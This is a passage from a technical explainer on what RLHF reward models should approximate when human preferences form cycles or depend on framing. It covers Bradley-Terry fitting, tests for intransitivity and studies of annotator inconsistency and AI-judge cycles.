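# What a reward model should approximate when human preferences are intransitive or depend on framing

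## What a reward model is fitted to, and three candidate targets

A reward model gives each response a score. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train another model, usually a language model that answers questions for the public. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick one.

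The fitting procedure treats those picks as if they came from one stable ranking, but sometimes they did not. People may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, and they may reverse a choice when they see the same two options presented differently. No single ranking agrees with all such choices, so the developer has to decide what the scores should match. Economists and psychologists have long argued over three candidates: what people choose, what they would prefer if they made no mistakes, and how well things go for them afterwards.

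### From a pairwise label to a trained model

For a basic label, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Interfaces differ in how much detail they record. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows a five-point scale that allows a tie and an eight-point scale, from the early work on Anthropic's Claude, that forces a direction. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) explains that, before training, developers often reduce each judgement to a chosen and a rejected response and drop the size of the difference.

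*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a well-known version of the procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, six from four responses and 36 from nine. Pairs from a single ranking cannot form a cycle, so this method hides any cycle in one annotator's judgements. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted, guided by written instructions. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

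Such labels are judgements that depend on more than the quality of the response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity as influences, and adds that a labeller may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the modern form in a few steps. Give each response a positive strength $p$, and let the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ be $p(y)/(p(y)+p(y'))$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(y)}$ then gives

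$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}} = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a score gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score on its own does not show whether a response is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons outside the training set, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream.

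The model learns its scores by minimising a loss. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 2 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 below. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The InstructGPT researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch, because a reward model trained on them as separate examples overfitted after one pass through the data.

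The fitted score then stands in for the human judge. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

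where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a model flexible enough to take any form, the solution is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this step as tilting the starting distribution by the reward. When one response scores $\beta$ more than another, training multiplies the odds of writing it instead of the other by $e$, or about 2.7. A wrong score gap therefore changes what users get to read.

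### An invented example

Suppose a user asks for buying advice and a language model produces three answers. Answer A is blunt and accurate, B is balanced, and C is long and warm but oversells. The example and all its numbers are invented.

Annotators compare the answers two at a time. In the "keep" frame they pick the answer to keep, and in the "discard" frame they pick the one to throw away. Separately, users who followed each answer rated the next four days, with higher numbers for better days.

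| Invented data | Results |
|---|---|
| "Keep" frame: annotators' choices | A over B, 60%; B over C, 60%; C over A, 70% |
| "Discard" frame: surviving answers | A survives B, 60%; B survives C, 60%; A survives C, 65% |
| Users' ratings of days 1, 2, 3 and 4 | A: 4, 4, 6, 8; B: 7, 7, 7, 7; C: 9, 3, 2, 2 |

The two frames give the same preference between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. When asked what to keep, 70% of annotators keep C, but when asked what to discard, 65% throw it away.

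### Cycles and frames

Preferences are intransitive when they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The invented "keep" choices have this form. No set of scores can reproduce them, and the proof takes three lines:

1. Most annotators choose A over B, so $r(A) > r(B)$.
2. Most annotators choose B over C, so $r(B) > r(C)$, and therefore $r(A) > r(C)$.
3. Most annotators choose C over A, so $r(C) > r(A)$, which contradicts the line above.

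The argument holds for any model in which the response with the higher score wins more than half the time, whether or not the model uses a sigmoid, and regardless of network size or the number of training labels. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same point about several alternatives to Bradley-Terry, including the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings.

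Bradley-Terry also rules out many preference patterns that contain no cycle, because it requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. A 60% win rate means odds of 3 to 2. If A beats B at those odds and B beats C at the same odds, A must beat C at 9 to 4, which is 69%. The invented figure for the "discard" frame, 65%, is close to this. In the "keep" frame, A beats C only 30% of the time, which is the reverse of the preference the model requires.

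Even careful annotators can produce cycles. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, accuracy might decide one pair and warmth another. Pooling can also produce cycles, even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. A cycle in pooled percentages therefore does not prove that any one person's preferences are cyclic.

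A frame is a feature of how someone presents a choice that does not change the options. A framing effect occurs when people's choices change with the frame. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite the standard example, in which "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices although the information is identical. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, notes that the visual display of choices also influences annotators' preferences. The "keep" and "discard" wordings in the invented example look similarly interchangeable, since keeping C and discarding A leave the annotator with the same answer.

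Calling something a frame involves a judgement about what ought to matter. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* defines a preference reversal as a change in preference between two "normatively equivalent" methods of asking, and counts every such change as a bias. The definition applies only after someone has decided that the methods are equivalent. Which answer is more accurate and which is more supportive are different questions, so it should be no surprise if the replies differ. Asking for the more "helpful" answer can hide the same difference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

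### Targets and estimators

The target is what the reward model would match if it were right. The estimator is the method for approximating the target, comprising the labels, the loss and the type of model. Psychometricians make a related distinction between a construct (the thing to measure) and an indicator (the instrument that measures it), and Ghafouri and colleagues bring this distinction into the debate on RLHF.

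Different estimators can share a target. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares two ways to estimate the same win rates in a toy problem where the true preferences fit a score. One method learns a score for each response, and the other learns a separate win rate for each pair. The scoring method is more accurate with the same labels because each score draws on every comparison involving that response, while each separate win rate draws only on the labels for its own pair. Greater accuracy is a reason to prefer one estimator, but it doesn't determine what the win rates should represent.

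Conversely, a developer can keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change the target by using different labels: annotators' original choices, those choices corrected for mistakes, or comparisons based on how users fared.

The distinction also determines which errors more data can correct. Annotation noise is variation in labels that would average out if annotators repeated the same judgement under the same conditions. Bias is a systematic departure of choices from the target, and repetition does not remove it. Because bias is defined relative to the target, the same behaviour can be bias under one target and good data under another. The invented 70% for C is the quantity to learn if the developer wants to predict what people keep, but some or all of it may be bias if the developer wants a preference free of framing.

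Even when the target is clear, the labels may not be enough to determine it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that look the same in the data. The invented percentages raise this problem. Most annotators may really prefer C to A, with the word "discard" distorting their choice, or they may really prefer A, with the word "keep" distorting it. Both explanations fit the table, and more labels of the same kind would not show which is right.

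### Three candidate targets

Under revealed choice, the target is which response annotators pick, or how often they pick it, with no correction to their choices. The idea comes from economics, where, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), it promised to derive a person's preferences directly from their choices. A strict behaviourist equates the two. On that reading, according to *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a fitted value function is an empirical regularity for predicting choices, like a formula for the movement of a falling leaf, and has no moral authority. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* uses "revealed" more loosely, whether the preference existed beforehand or the person constructed it on the spot.

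Revealed choice has the advantage that a developer can check it by setting some comparisons aside and counting how many the model predicts. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, but they worry that similar variability can come from an annotator with no preference at all, or from wording and presentation order. Also, when frames disagree, as they do for A and C in the invented data, there is no single revealed choice until the developer names a frame or a mixture of frames.

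The standard loss leads to revealed choice by default. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators choose $y$ over $y'$, and write $d$ for the score gap $r(y) - r(y')$. The average loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

Its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss reaches its minimum where $\sigma(d) = p$. For a single pair, in other words, the best gap is the one that reproduces the choice frequency. A 60% majority gives a gap of 0.41, whether the majority formed through taste, haste or the layout of the screen. (A cycle prevents the scores from reaching this optimum on every pair at once.)

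The usual tests also measure success by annotators' choices. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, and labellers chose the largest InstructGPT model's outputs over those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, 85% of the time. A reward model that had learned its annotators' mistakes could do just as well on both measures.

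True preference is what the person would prefer without mistakes, bias or irrelevant features of presentation. A developer with this target wants to know what annotators would pick under those conditions, and treats their recorded choices as evidence about it. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, sets out the reasoning, which comes from behavioural welfare economics. Its proponents still assume that each person has complete and consistent preferences that do not depend on context, but they no longer assume that choices reliably reveal them. They explain an actual choice as the combined effect of true preference and bias. This target appeals to developers because hardly anyone wants a reward model to learn to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

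Sugden doubts that there is always a true preference to find. He imagines a prizewinner who can take €100 for sure or a 50–50 lottery that pays €250 or nothing. Someone who sees both prizes as gains may find the lottery attractive, while someone who already feels €100 richer may see a possible loss and decline. He argues that asking which frame is correct is a category mistake. The axioms of rational choice don't settle the matter, because they require a consistent ranking without determining which one. His objection is strong when the frames are just two ways of looking at the same thing, but weaker when an annotator missed a factual error and would change the label on learning of it, because the original label was then a mistake in the ordinary sense.

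Experienced utility is how good the consequences are for the person who lives through them. A developer who takes it as the target is no longer asking about anyone's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, contrast it with decision utility, the weight an outcome has in people's decisions. Their example is a patient whose amnesia is so severe that he forgets each morning that one of his two toasters gave him an electric shock. He remains indifferent between the toasters, so his choices don't reflect that one of them hurts him.

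Kahneman and colleagues' basic measure is instant utility, how pleasant or unpleasant a moment is. Total utility combines the moments of an episode by explicit rules, whereas remembered utility is the person's own later judgement of the episode and can differ from the total. To fit a reward model to this target, the developer needs reports from users after they have acted, like the daily ratings in the invented table, because an annotator who compares two pieces of buying advice has not bought anything. They apply the criterion only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard. For some requests, experience is not the only relevant standard. A person may want an unwelcome medical fact, for example, without expecting to feel better for knowing it.

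Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should aim to meet normative standards suited to its role, which the people with a stake in it negotiate and agree on, rather than to match preferences. Annotators might then judge whether a response meets the standard of a good assistant, whatever they personally like. But these would still be human judgements, and the paper on medical treatments defines its reversals for this kind of judgement, about which of two treatments is more ethical. A developer who trains on norms therefore still needs a rule for judgements that run in a circle or change with the wording.

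## Testing whether cycles and framing effects are real

Labels can form a cycle because an annotator has intransitive preferences, because the annotator made a mistake, or because the developer pooled labels from people who disagree. Similarly, a label that changes with the wording might have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

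### Repeating comparisons

A developer can start by showing the same annotator the same comparison twice. If nothing else has changed, a different label the second time is annotation noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators do not remember their first answer. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000.

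Suppose an annotator has a stable preference but gives the opposite label with probability $e$, independently each time. Two labels for the same pair disagree when exactly one of them is flipped, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. A flip rate of 20% therefore makes 32% of repeats disagree. With 20 repeats from a single annotator, the standard error on that 32% is about 10 percentage points, so a precise estimate requires pooling across annotators.

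Few preference datasets have the same person rate the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues approximated this by searching two datasets for similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PluriHarms prompts were similar rather than identical, so annotators may have had good reason for some of the differences. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check that used 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% were inconsistent.

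In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator had scored exactly the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
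| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the response or the task | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeats the question |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view that has not fully settled | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. The categories call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, repair the task where it causes artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

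The researchers included only cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases do not show how common each category is. The sorting also relies on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from their definition of the category.

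### Counting cycles against chance

In the next test, one annotator compares all three pairs from a set of three responses. Three binary choices have eight possible patterns. Six of them match a ranking and two are cycles, so an annotator who flips a coin each time produces a cycle in 25% of triples.

Annotators with perfectly transitive preferences also produce cycles if they make errors. Suppose someone ranks the responses A-B-C but flips each label with probability $e$. A cycle appears if only the A–C label flips, or if the other two labels flip and A–C does not. The total probability is

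$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

If an annotator's preferences are transitive but each recorded choice has an independent 20% chance of being flipped, cycles will appear in about 16% of triples and repeated comparisons will disagree about 32% of the time. Under these assumptions, the cycle rate is exactly half the repeat disagreement rate, so the repeats provide a benchmark. A developer who sees these two rates has no evidence of intransitive preferences.

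A higher cycle rate suggests that the cycles are real, but errors may be more common on some pairs than on others. An annotator might be certain about A against B and B against C, but find A and C so different that they have to guess. That annotator would produce a cycle half the time, even with a stable ranking.

Cycle counts also depend on how many responses the annotator compares. With four responses, an annotator who flips a coin for each pair produces at least one cycle 62.5% of the time, because only 24 of the 64 possible patterns of choices match a ranking. The share of cyclic triples is easier to compare across datasets than the share of prompts with any cycle, but it can also mislead, because a single reversed pair can create one cyclic triple or many. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who ranks 102 numbered items in numerical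 order except for one reversed pair. Reversing items 0 and 2 creates one cyclic triple, while reversing items 0 and 101 creates 100.

### Weak stochastic transitivity

With enough labels per pair, a developer can test choice frequencies instead of individual patterns. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A beats C at least half the time. An annotator with a stable ranking satisfies it if every flip rate is below 50%, because most labels on each pair then match the ranking.

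The invented "keep" data violate the condition because A beats B and B beats C, but A beats C only 30% of the time. The "discard" data satisfy it.

Before relying on such a result, the developer needs to check the number of labels. A fair coin produces at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 in 100 only about 3% of the time. If annotators are indifferent, however, each majority is a coin toss, and a quarter of triples will seem to violate the condition however many labels the developer collects. Regenwetter and colleagues warn about this problem in experiments that force a choice. Allowing annotators to report a tie makes the problem easier to detect.

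Even a well-established violation does not show that any annotator is intransitive, because pooling consistent annotators can produce a cycle, as in the earlier example of three annotators. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. A slightly different mixture of rankings reproduces the invented "keep" percentages exactly:

| Ranking (invented) | Share of annotators | A over B | B over C | C over A |
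|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 30% | yes | yes | no |
| B-C-A | 30% | no | yes | yes |
| C-A-B | 30% | yes | no | yes |
| C-B-A | 10% | no | no | yes |
| Total choosing "yes" | | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The paradox can also arise within one person. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student repeatedly offers his advisor two of three meeting places. She teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. As a result, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This pattern looks irrational, but her ranking is transitive at every moment and changes with her location. An annotator might similarly care most about accuracy in one session and warmth in the next.

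### The triangle inequality

A stricter test asks whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the percentages. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A ranking cannot make all three true, because they form a cycle. It cannot make all three false either, because their opposites also form a cycle. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true, and averaging over any mixture of rankings gives

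$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

This condition is the triangle inequality. The invented "keep" data give $0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.9$, just under the limit of 2, so annotators with transitive rankings could have produced them. But with 100 independent labels per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.08, so the true value could easily be above 2.

Choices can violate weak stochastic transitivity without violating the triangle inequality, and vice versa. The advisor violates weak stochastic transitivity, but her frequencies sum to exactly 2, which the triangle inequality allows. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second advisor, who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majorities are transitive, but his sum is $0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1$, which violates the triangle inequality. If he had a ranking on every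 occasion, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

Neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive. People who choose by coin flip pass with a sum of 1.5, and so does a group in which half the members have a cycle in one direction and half have the reverse cycle. A person with a single transitive ranking can fail by making more errors on one pair than on the others. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives the example of someone who ranks A above B above C and errs 5% of the time on A–B and B–C but 25% of the time on A–C. The sum is $0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15$.

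The mixture explanation fits most pooled data. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across people, many from studies designed to find intransitive preferences. Twelve fell outside the limits for a mixture of rankings, but only four did so by a statistically significant amount, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. They caution that some of the original studies let people see or revise earlier choices, which may have made the choices less independent than the test assumes.

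A developer can learn more by having each annotator label all three pairs. If the annotators have the fixed rankings in the table above and make no errors, no individual will produce a cycle. If each annotator instead makes independent choices at the rates of 60%, 60% and 70%, 30% of their triples will be cycles. The pooled percentages are the same in both cases, so a developer who assigns each pair to different people cannot tell the two cases apart.

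### The dispute over individual people

The best-known claim that individuals have intransitive preferences comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, where a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Each participant faced each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to limit memory effects. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity and concluded that individuals could behave intransitively.

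Tversky's evidence for intransitivity is weaker than its reputation suggests. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitive choices. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) later showed that he used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations was significant under the right one. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same eight people's choices against the triangle inequality. Six people's choice frequencies violated it, but only one person's did so significantly.

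Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used updated versions of Tversky's gambles and added two new sets, one with equal average payoffs and one with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, two significantly violated the triangle inequality, both from the same student. At a 5% error rate, chance alone would produce two or three such violations.

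The replication also shows that raw cycle counts can be very misleading. Each combination contained 200 triples, so choosing by coin flip would produce about 50 cycles. The two combinations with significant violations had 29 and 46 cycles, while those that passed had anywhere from 0 to 55. A person may produce many cycles because they are close to indifferent.

Regenwetter and colleagues concluded there was little evidence of intransitive preferences. In simulations, their test rejected 77% of randomly chosen alternatives that violated the mixture model. But those alternatives all lay outside the triangle limits, and the test can't detect people who switch between opposite cycles, because their choice frequencies lie inside the limits. The researchers accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. Their results therefore show that transitive preferences can explain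 most of the choices, but not that people's preferences are transitive.

### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to resolve the deadlock by using how long each choice took, which choice frequencies leave out. Their method relies on the finding from psychology that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference.

1. Each time a person compares $x$ and $y$, let $V$ be the strength of preference for $x$ at that moment. The person chooses $x$ if $V$ is positive and $y$ if it is negative. $V$ varies from one occasion to the next, and its average is the underlying preference.
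2. Choice frequencies show only how often $V$ is positive. Suppose $V$ is $+1$ on 60% of occasions and $-3$ on the other 40%. The person chooses $x$ most of the time, but the average is $-0.6$, which favours $y$.
3. Response times expose this pattern. The strong preferences for $y$ lead to quick choices, while the weak preferences for $x$ lead to slow ones.
4. Now suppose that, for every time limit, the person made at least as many choices of $x$ as of $y$ within the limit. Then at every strength $s$, $V$ is above $s$ at least as often as it is below $-s$. The average of $V$ equals
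$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(V>s)-P(V<-s)\big]\,ds,$$
so it cannot be negative. The person prefers $x$, or is at worst indifferent, whatever the shape of the noise.
5. Apply the test to every pair in a loop. If it shows strict preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A, the underlying preferences are intransitive.

The last step also covers people whose rankings change. If each option has a score at every moment, the average preference for A over B is the difference between their average scores, $a-b$. The differences around the loop sum to $(a-b)+(b-c)+(c-a)=0$, so they cannot all be positive. The advisor with three classrooms would not count as intransitive, as long as her response times reflect how much nearer one place is than the other.

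Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with lotteries. In the first, 60 people chose between 20 pairs of lotteries, with 12 repeats in each of four conditions. In the second, 30 people chose between ten pairs, with 20 repeats each, while lying in a brain scanner. For many loops of three or more lotteries, the response times were not informative enough to establish every preference:

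| Average across people | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loops in which the method identified every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that were intransitive | 19% | 14% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations that the method confirmed as intransitive | 19% | 40% |

Some cycles survive a test that allows for very general kinds of noise, but most violations of weak stochastic transitivity remain ambiguous. In the second experiment, the share of a person's identified loops that were intransitive ranged across people from zero to half, with a median of 9%.

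These percentages need some caution because the mathematical result applies to exact distributions of response times, whereas the researchers estimated each distribution from a small number of choices. Loops also overlap, so one unusual preference can make several of them intransitive, as with the reversed pair among the 102 items.

The cycles follow a recognisable pattern. In the second experiment, the lotteries ran from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400, in steps of three percentage points and $25. Some people accepted a slightly lower chance for a slightly larger prize three times in a row, but preferred the better chance when they compared the two ends of that chain directly. A series of chatbot answers, each a little less accurate and a little warmer than the last, has a similar structure, so it would be a sensible place to look for cycles.

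Response times would be harder to use for chatbot answers than for lotteries. Someone can take in a prize and a probability at a glance, but the time needed to compare two long answers depends mostly on how long they are and how fast the person reads. The developer would have to separate reading time from decision time, and have the same person compare the same answers a dozen times or more without simply repeating a remembered choice.

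### Randomising the frame

Framing effects are easier to test than cycles because a developer can assign the frame at random. Half the annotators choose the answer to keep, and the other half choose the answer to discard. Any difference between the groups beyond sampling error is then due to the frame.

In the invented data, A's win rate against C is 30% in one frame and 65% in the other. With 100 annotators per frame, this gap is more than five standard errors. This shows that the wording changed the choices, but not which wording should count.

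The developer can also show both frames to the same people, some days apart. At least 35% would have to change their choice between A and C to produce the invented percentages. This design also needs repeats within each frame, because some people would change their choice even if the wording stayed the same. The developer should also randomise the position of each answer on the screen, since position is another frame.

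Ghafouri and colleagues looked for framing effects in PluriHarms by comparing three pairs of prompts that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

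| Pair of prompts | Average rating of each version | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The averages suggest that the 16.7% mixes two different things. For the reactor prompts, the wording moved the average by 15 points, as a framing effect would. For the app prompts, nearly as many individuals gave very different ratings, but the average hardly moved. Those differences could be annotation noise, or the wording could have pushed people in opposite directions. The data include no repeats of the same prompt, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

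Three pairs are also very few, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The two Goldman Sachs prompts are different questions, one about which degrees are common among senior executives and the other about where the chief executive studied. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a follow-up survey with two pairs of prompts and 15 participants, and found a significant shift for one pair but not the other.

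In their simulations with groups of five annotators, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If this difference holds generally, removing inconsistent annotators would make the resulting model stricter, so their inconsistency can't be treated as noise that cancels out.

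However, the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied across *different* prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that the person had rated. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe requests within a theme will have more variable ratings than someone who rates them all at 95. The filter may therefore remove discerning annotators along with erratic ones. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of annotators judged the prompts, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some verdicts close to the threshold would probably change under any regrouping.

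### Evidence from comparisons of model outputs

There is little direct evidence that individual people form cycles when they compare chatbot answers. The lottery experiments have the necessary repeated choices, but participants chose between short descriptions of prizes and probabilities. PRISM and PluriHarms concern AI systems, but they record ratings, and numbers on a single scale cannot form a cycle. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to choices. A change in wording that lowers every score by 15 points leaves every comparison the same, while a two-point change to a single score can reverse a close comparison.

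As Ghafouri and colleagues note, the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and varied wordings that such tests need. The case for intransitive preferences among annotators therefore rests largely on an analogy with choices between lotteries. The analogy is reasonable because both tasks involve trade-offs between attributes, but it doesn't give developers a rate of intransitivity to use in a reward model.

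### Cycles in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. These AI judges can compare every pair of answers cheaply, so their cycles are much easier to count. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, excluding items with ties. On average, a judge produced at least one cycle on 4.9% of items, and the worst judge did so on 6.7%.

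This is well below chance, since picking a winner at random from each pair would produce a cycle on 25% of items even with only three candidate answers. But the benchmark has correct answers, and judges may be less consistent on questions of taste. Fewer cycles did not mean higher accuracy, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fewest cycles but poor accuracy, while Qwen3-32B had the most cycles but good accuracy. Qwen3-32B's cycle rate also changed with the wording of the instructions, so whether an AI judge produces a cycle can depend on framing.

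Even a modest number of cycles can affect a ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, which ranks language models by having an AI judge compare each one with the same baseline model. Because the judge's preferences were not transitive, the ranking depended on which model was the baseline. When the researchers instead compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single score per model can therefore still be a useful summary when some comparisons form cycles, provided that each model is compared with more than one opponent.

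## Fitting one score to the choices as they stand

A developer who takes revealed choice as the target wants scores that match annotators' uncorrected choices. If those choices form a cycle, no scores can match all of them, but training still produces scores. These scores are a compromise that depends on both what annotators prefer and which comparisons the developer collects.

### The nearest fit

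Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the compromise is. They don't assume that each response has a true score. They start from two quantities that every preference dataset contains: the chance $p$ that annotators choose $y$ over $y'$, and the share $w$ of all comparisons that involve that pair. The argument has three steps:

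1. Let $q = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ be the model's prediction for the pair. The average loss from the first section is then $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$.
2. Even a perfect prediction, $q=p$, has some loss, because individual labels vary. The scores cannot change this part. Subtracting it leaves the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,
$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$
which is zero when the prediction is right and positive otherwise.
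3. Averaging over all pairs gives
$$\text{loss} = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w\,D(p\,\|\,q).$$

Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest weighted average divergence from the choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues call this a projection, by analogy with finding the point on a line closest to a point off the line. If the probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry model, the projection reproduces them on every pair the developer compared. Otherwise, it can't match them all, and an error on a pair with 1,000 labels adds ten times as much to the loss as the same error on a pair with 100.

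More labels do not remove the mismatch. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial sets of choice probabilities that had the same nearest Bradley-Terry scores, though the Bradley-Terry model fitted only the first set exactly. They trained small neural networks on up to 131,072 comparisons from each set, and the learned scores approached the same values in both cases. With the most data, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

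If the developer collects the same number of labels for each pair in the invented "keep" frame, the fitted scores are about −0.134 for A, 0 for B and 0.134 for C.

| Pair (invented data) | Annotators' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| B over C | 60% | 47% |
| C over A | 70% | 57% |

The scores rank the answers C-B-A, which reverses two of the three majority choices. The fit is poor, with an average divergence of 0.036, compared with 0.041 if all three answers had the same score. This order matches only 50% of individual labels, while B-C-A and C-A-B would each match 57%. Training doesn't produce either of those orders because it minimises the divergence, not the number of wrong predictions.

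The scores are close together, but reinforcement learning can magnify small gaps. If the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap of 0.268 between C and A multiplies the odds of writing C instead of A by about 15.

### The fitted order is the Borda order

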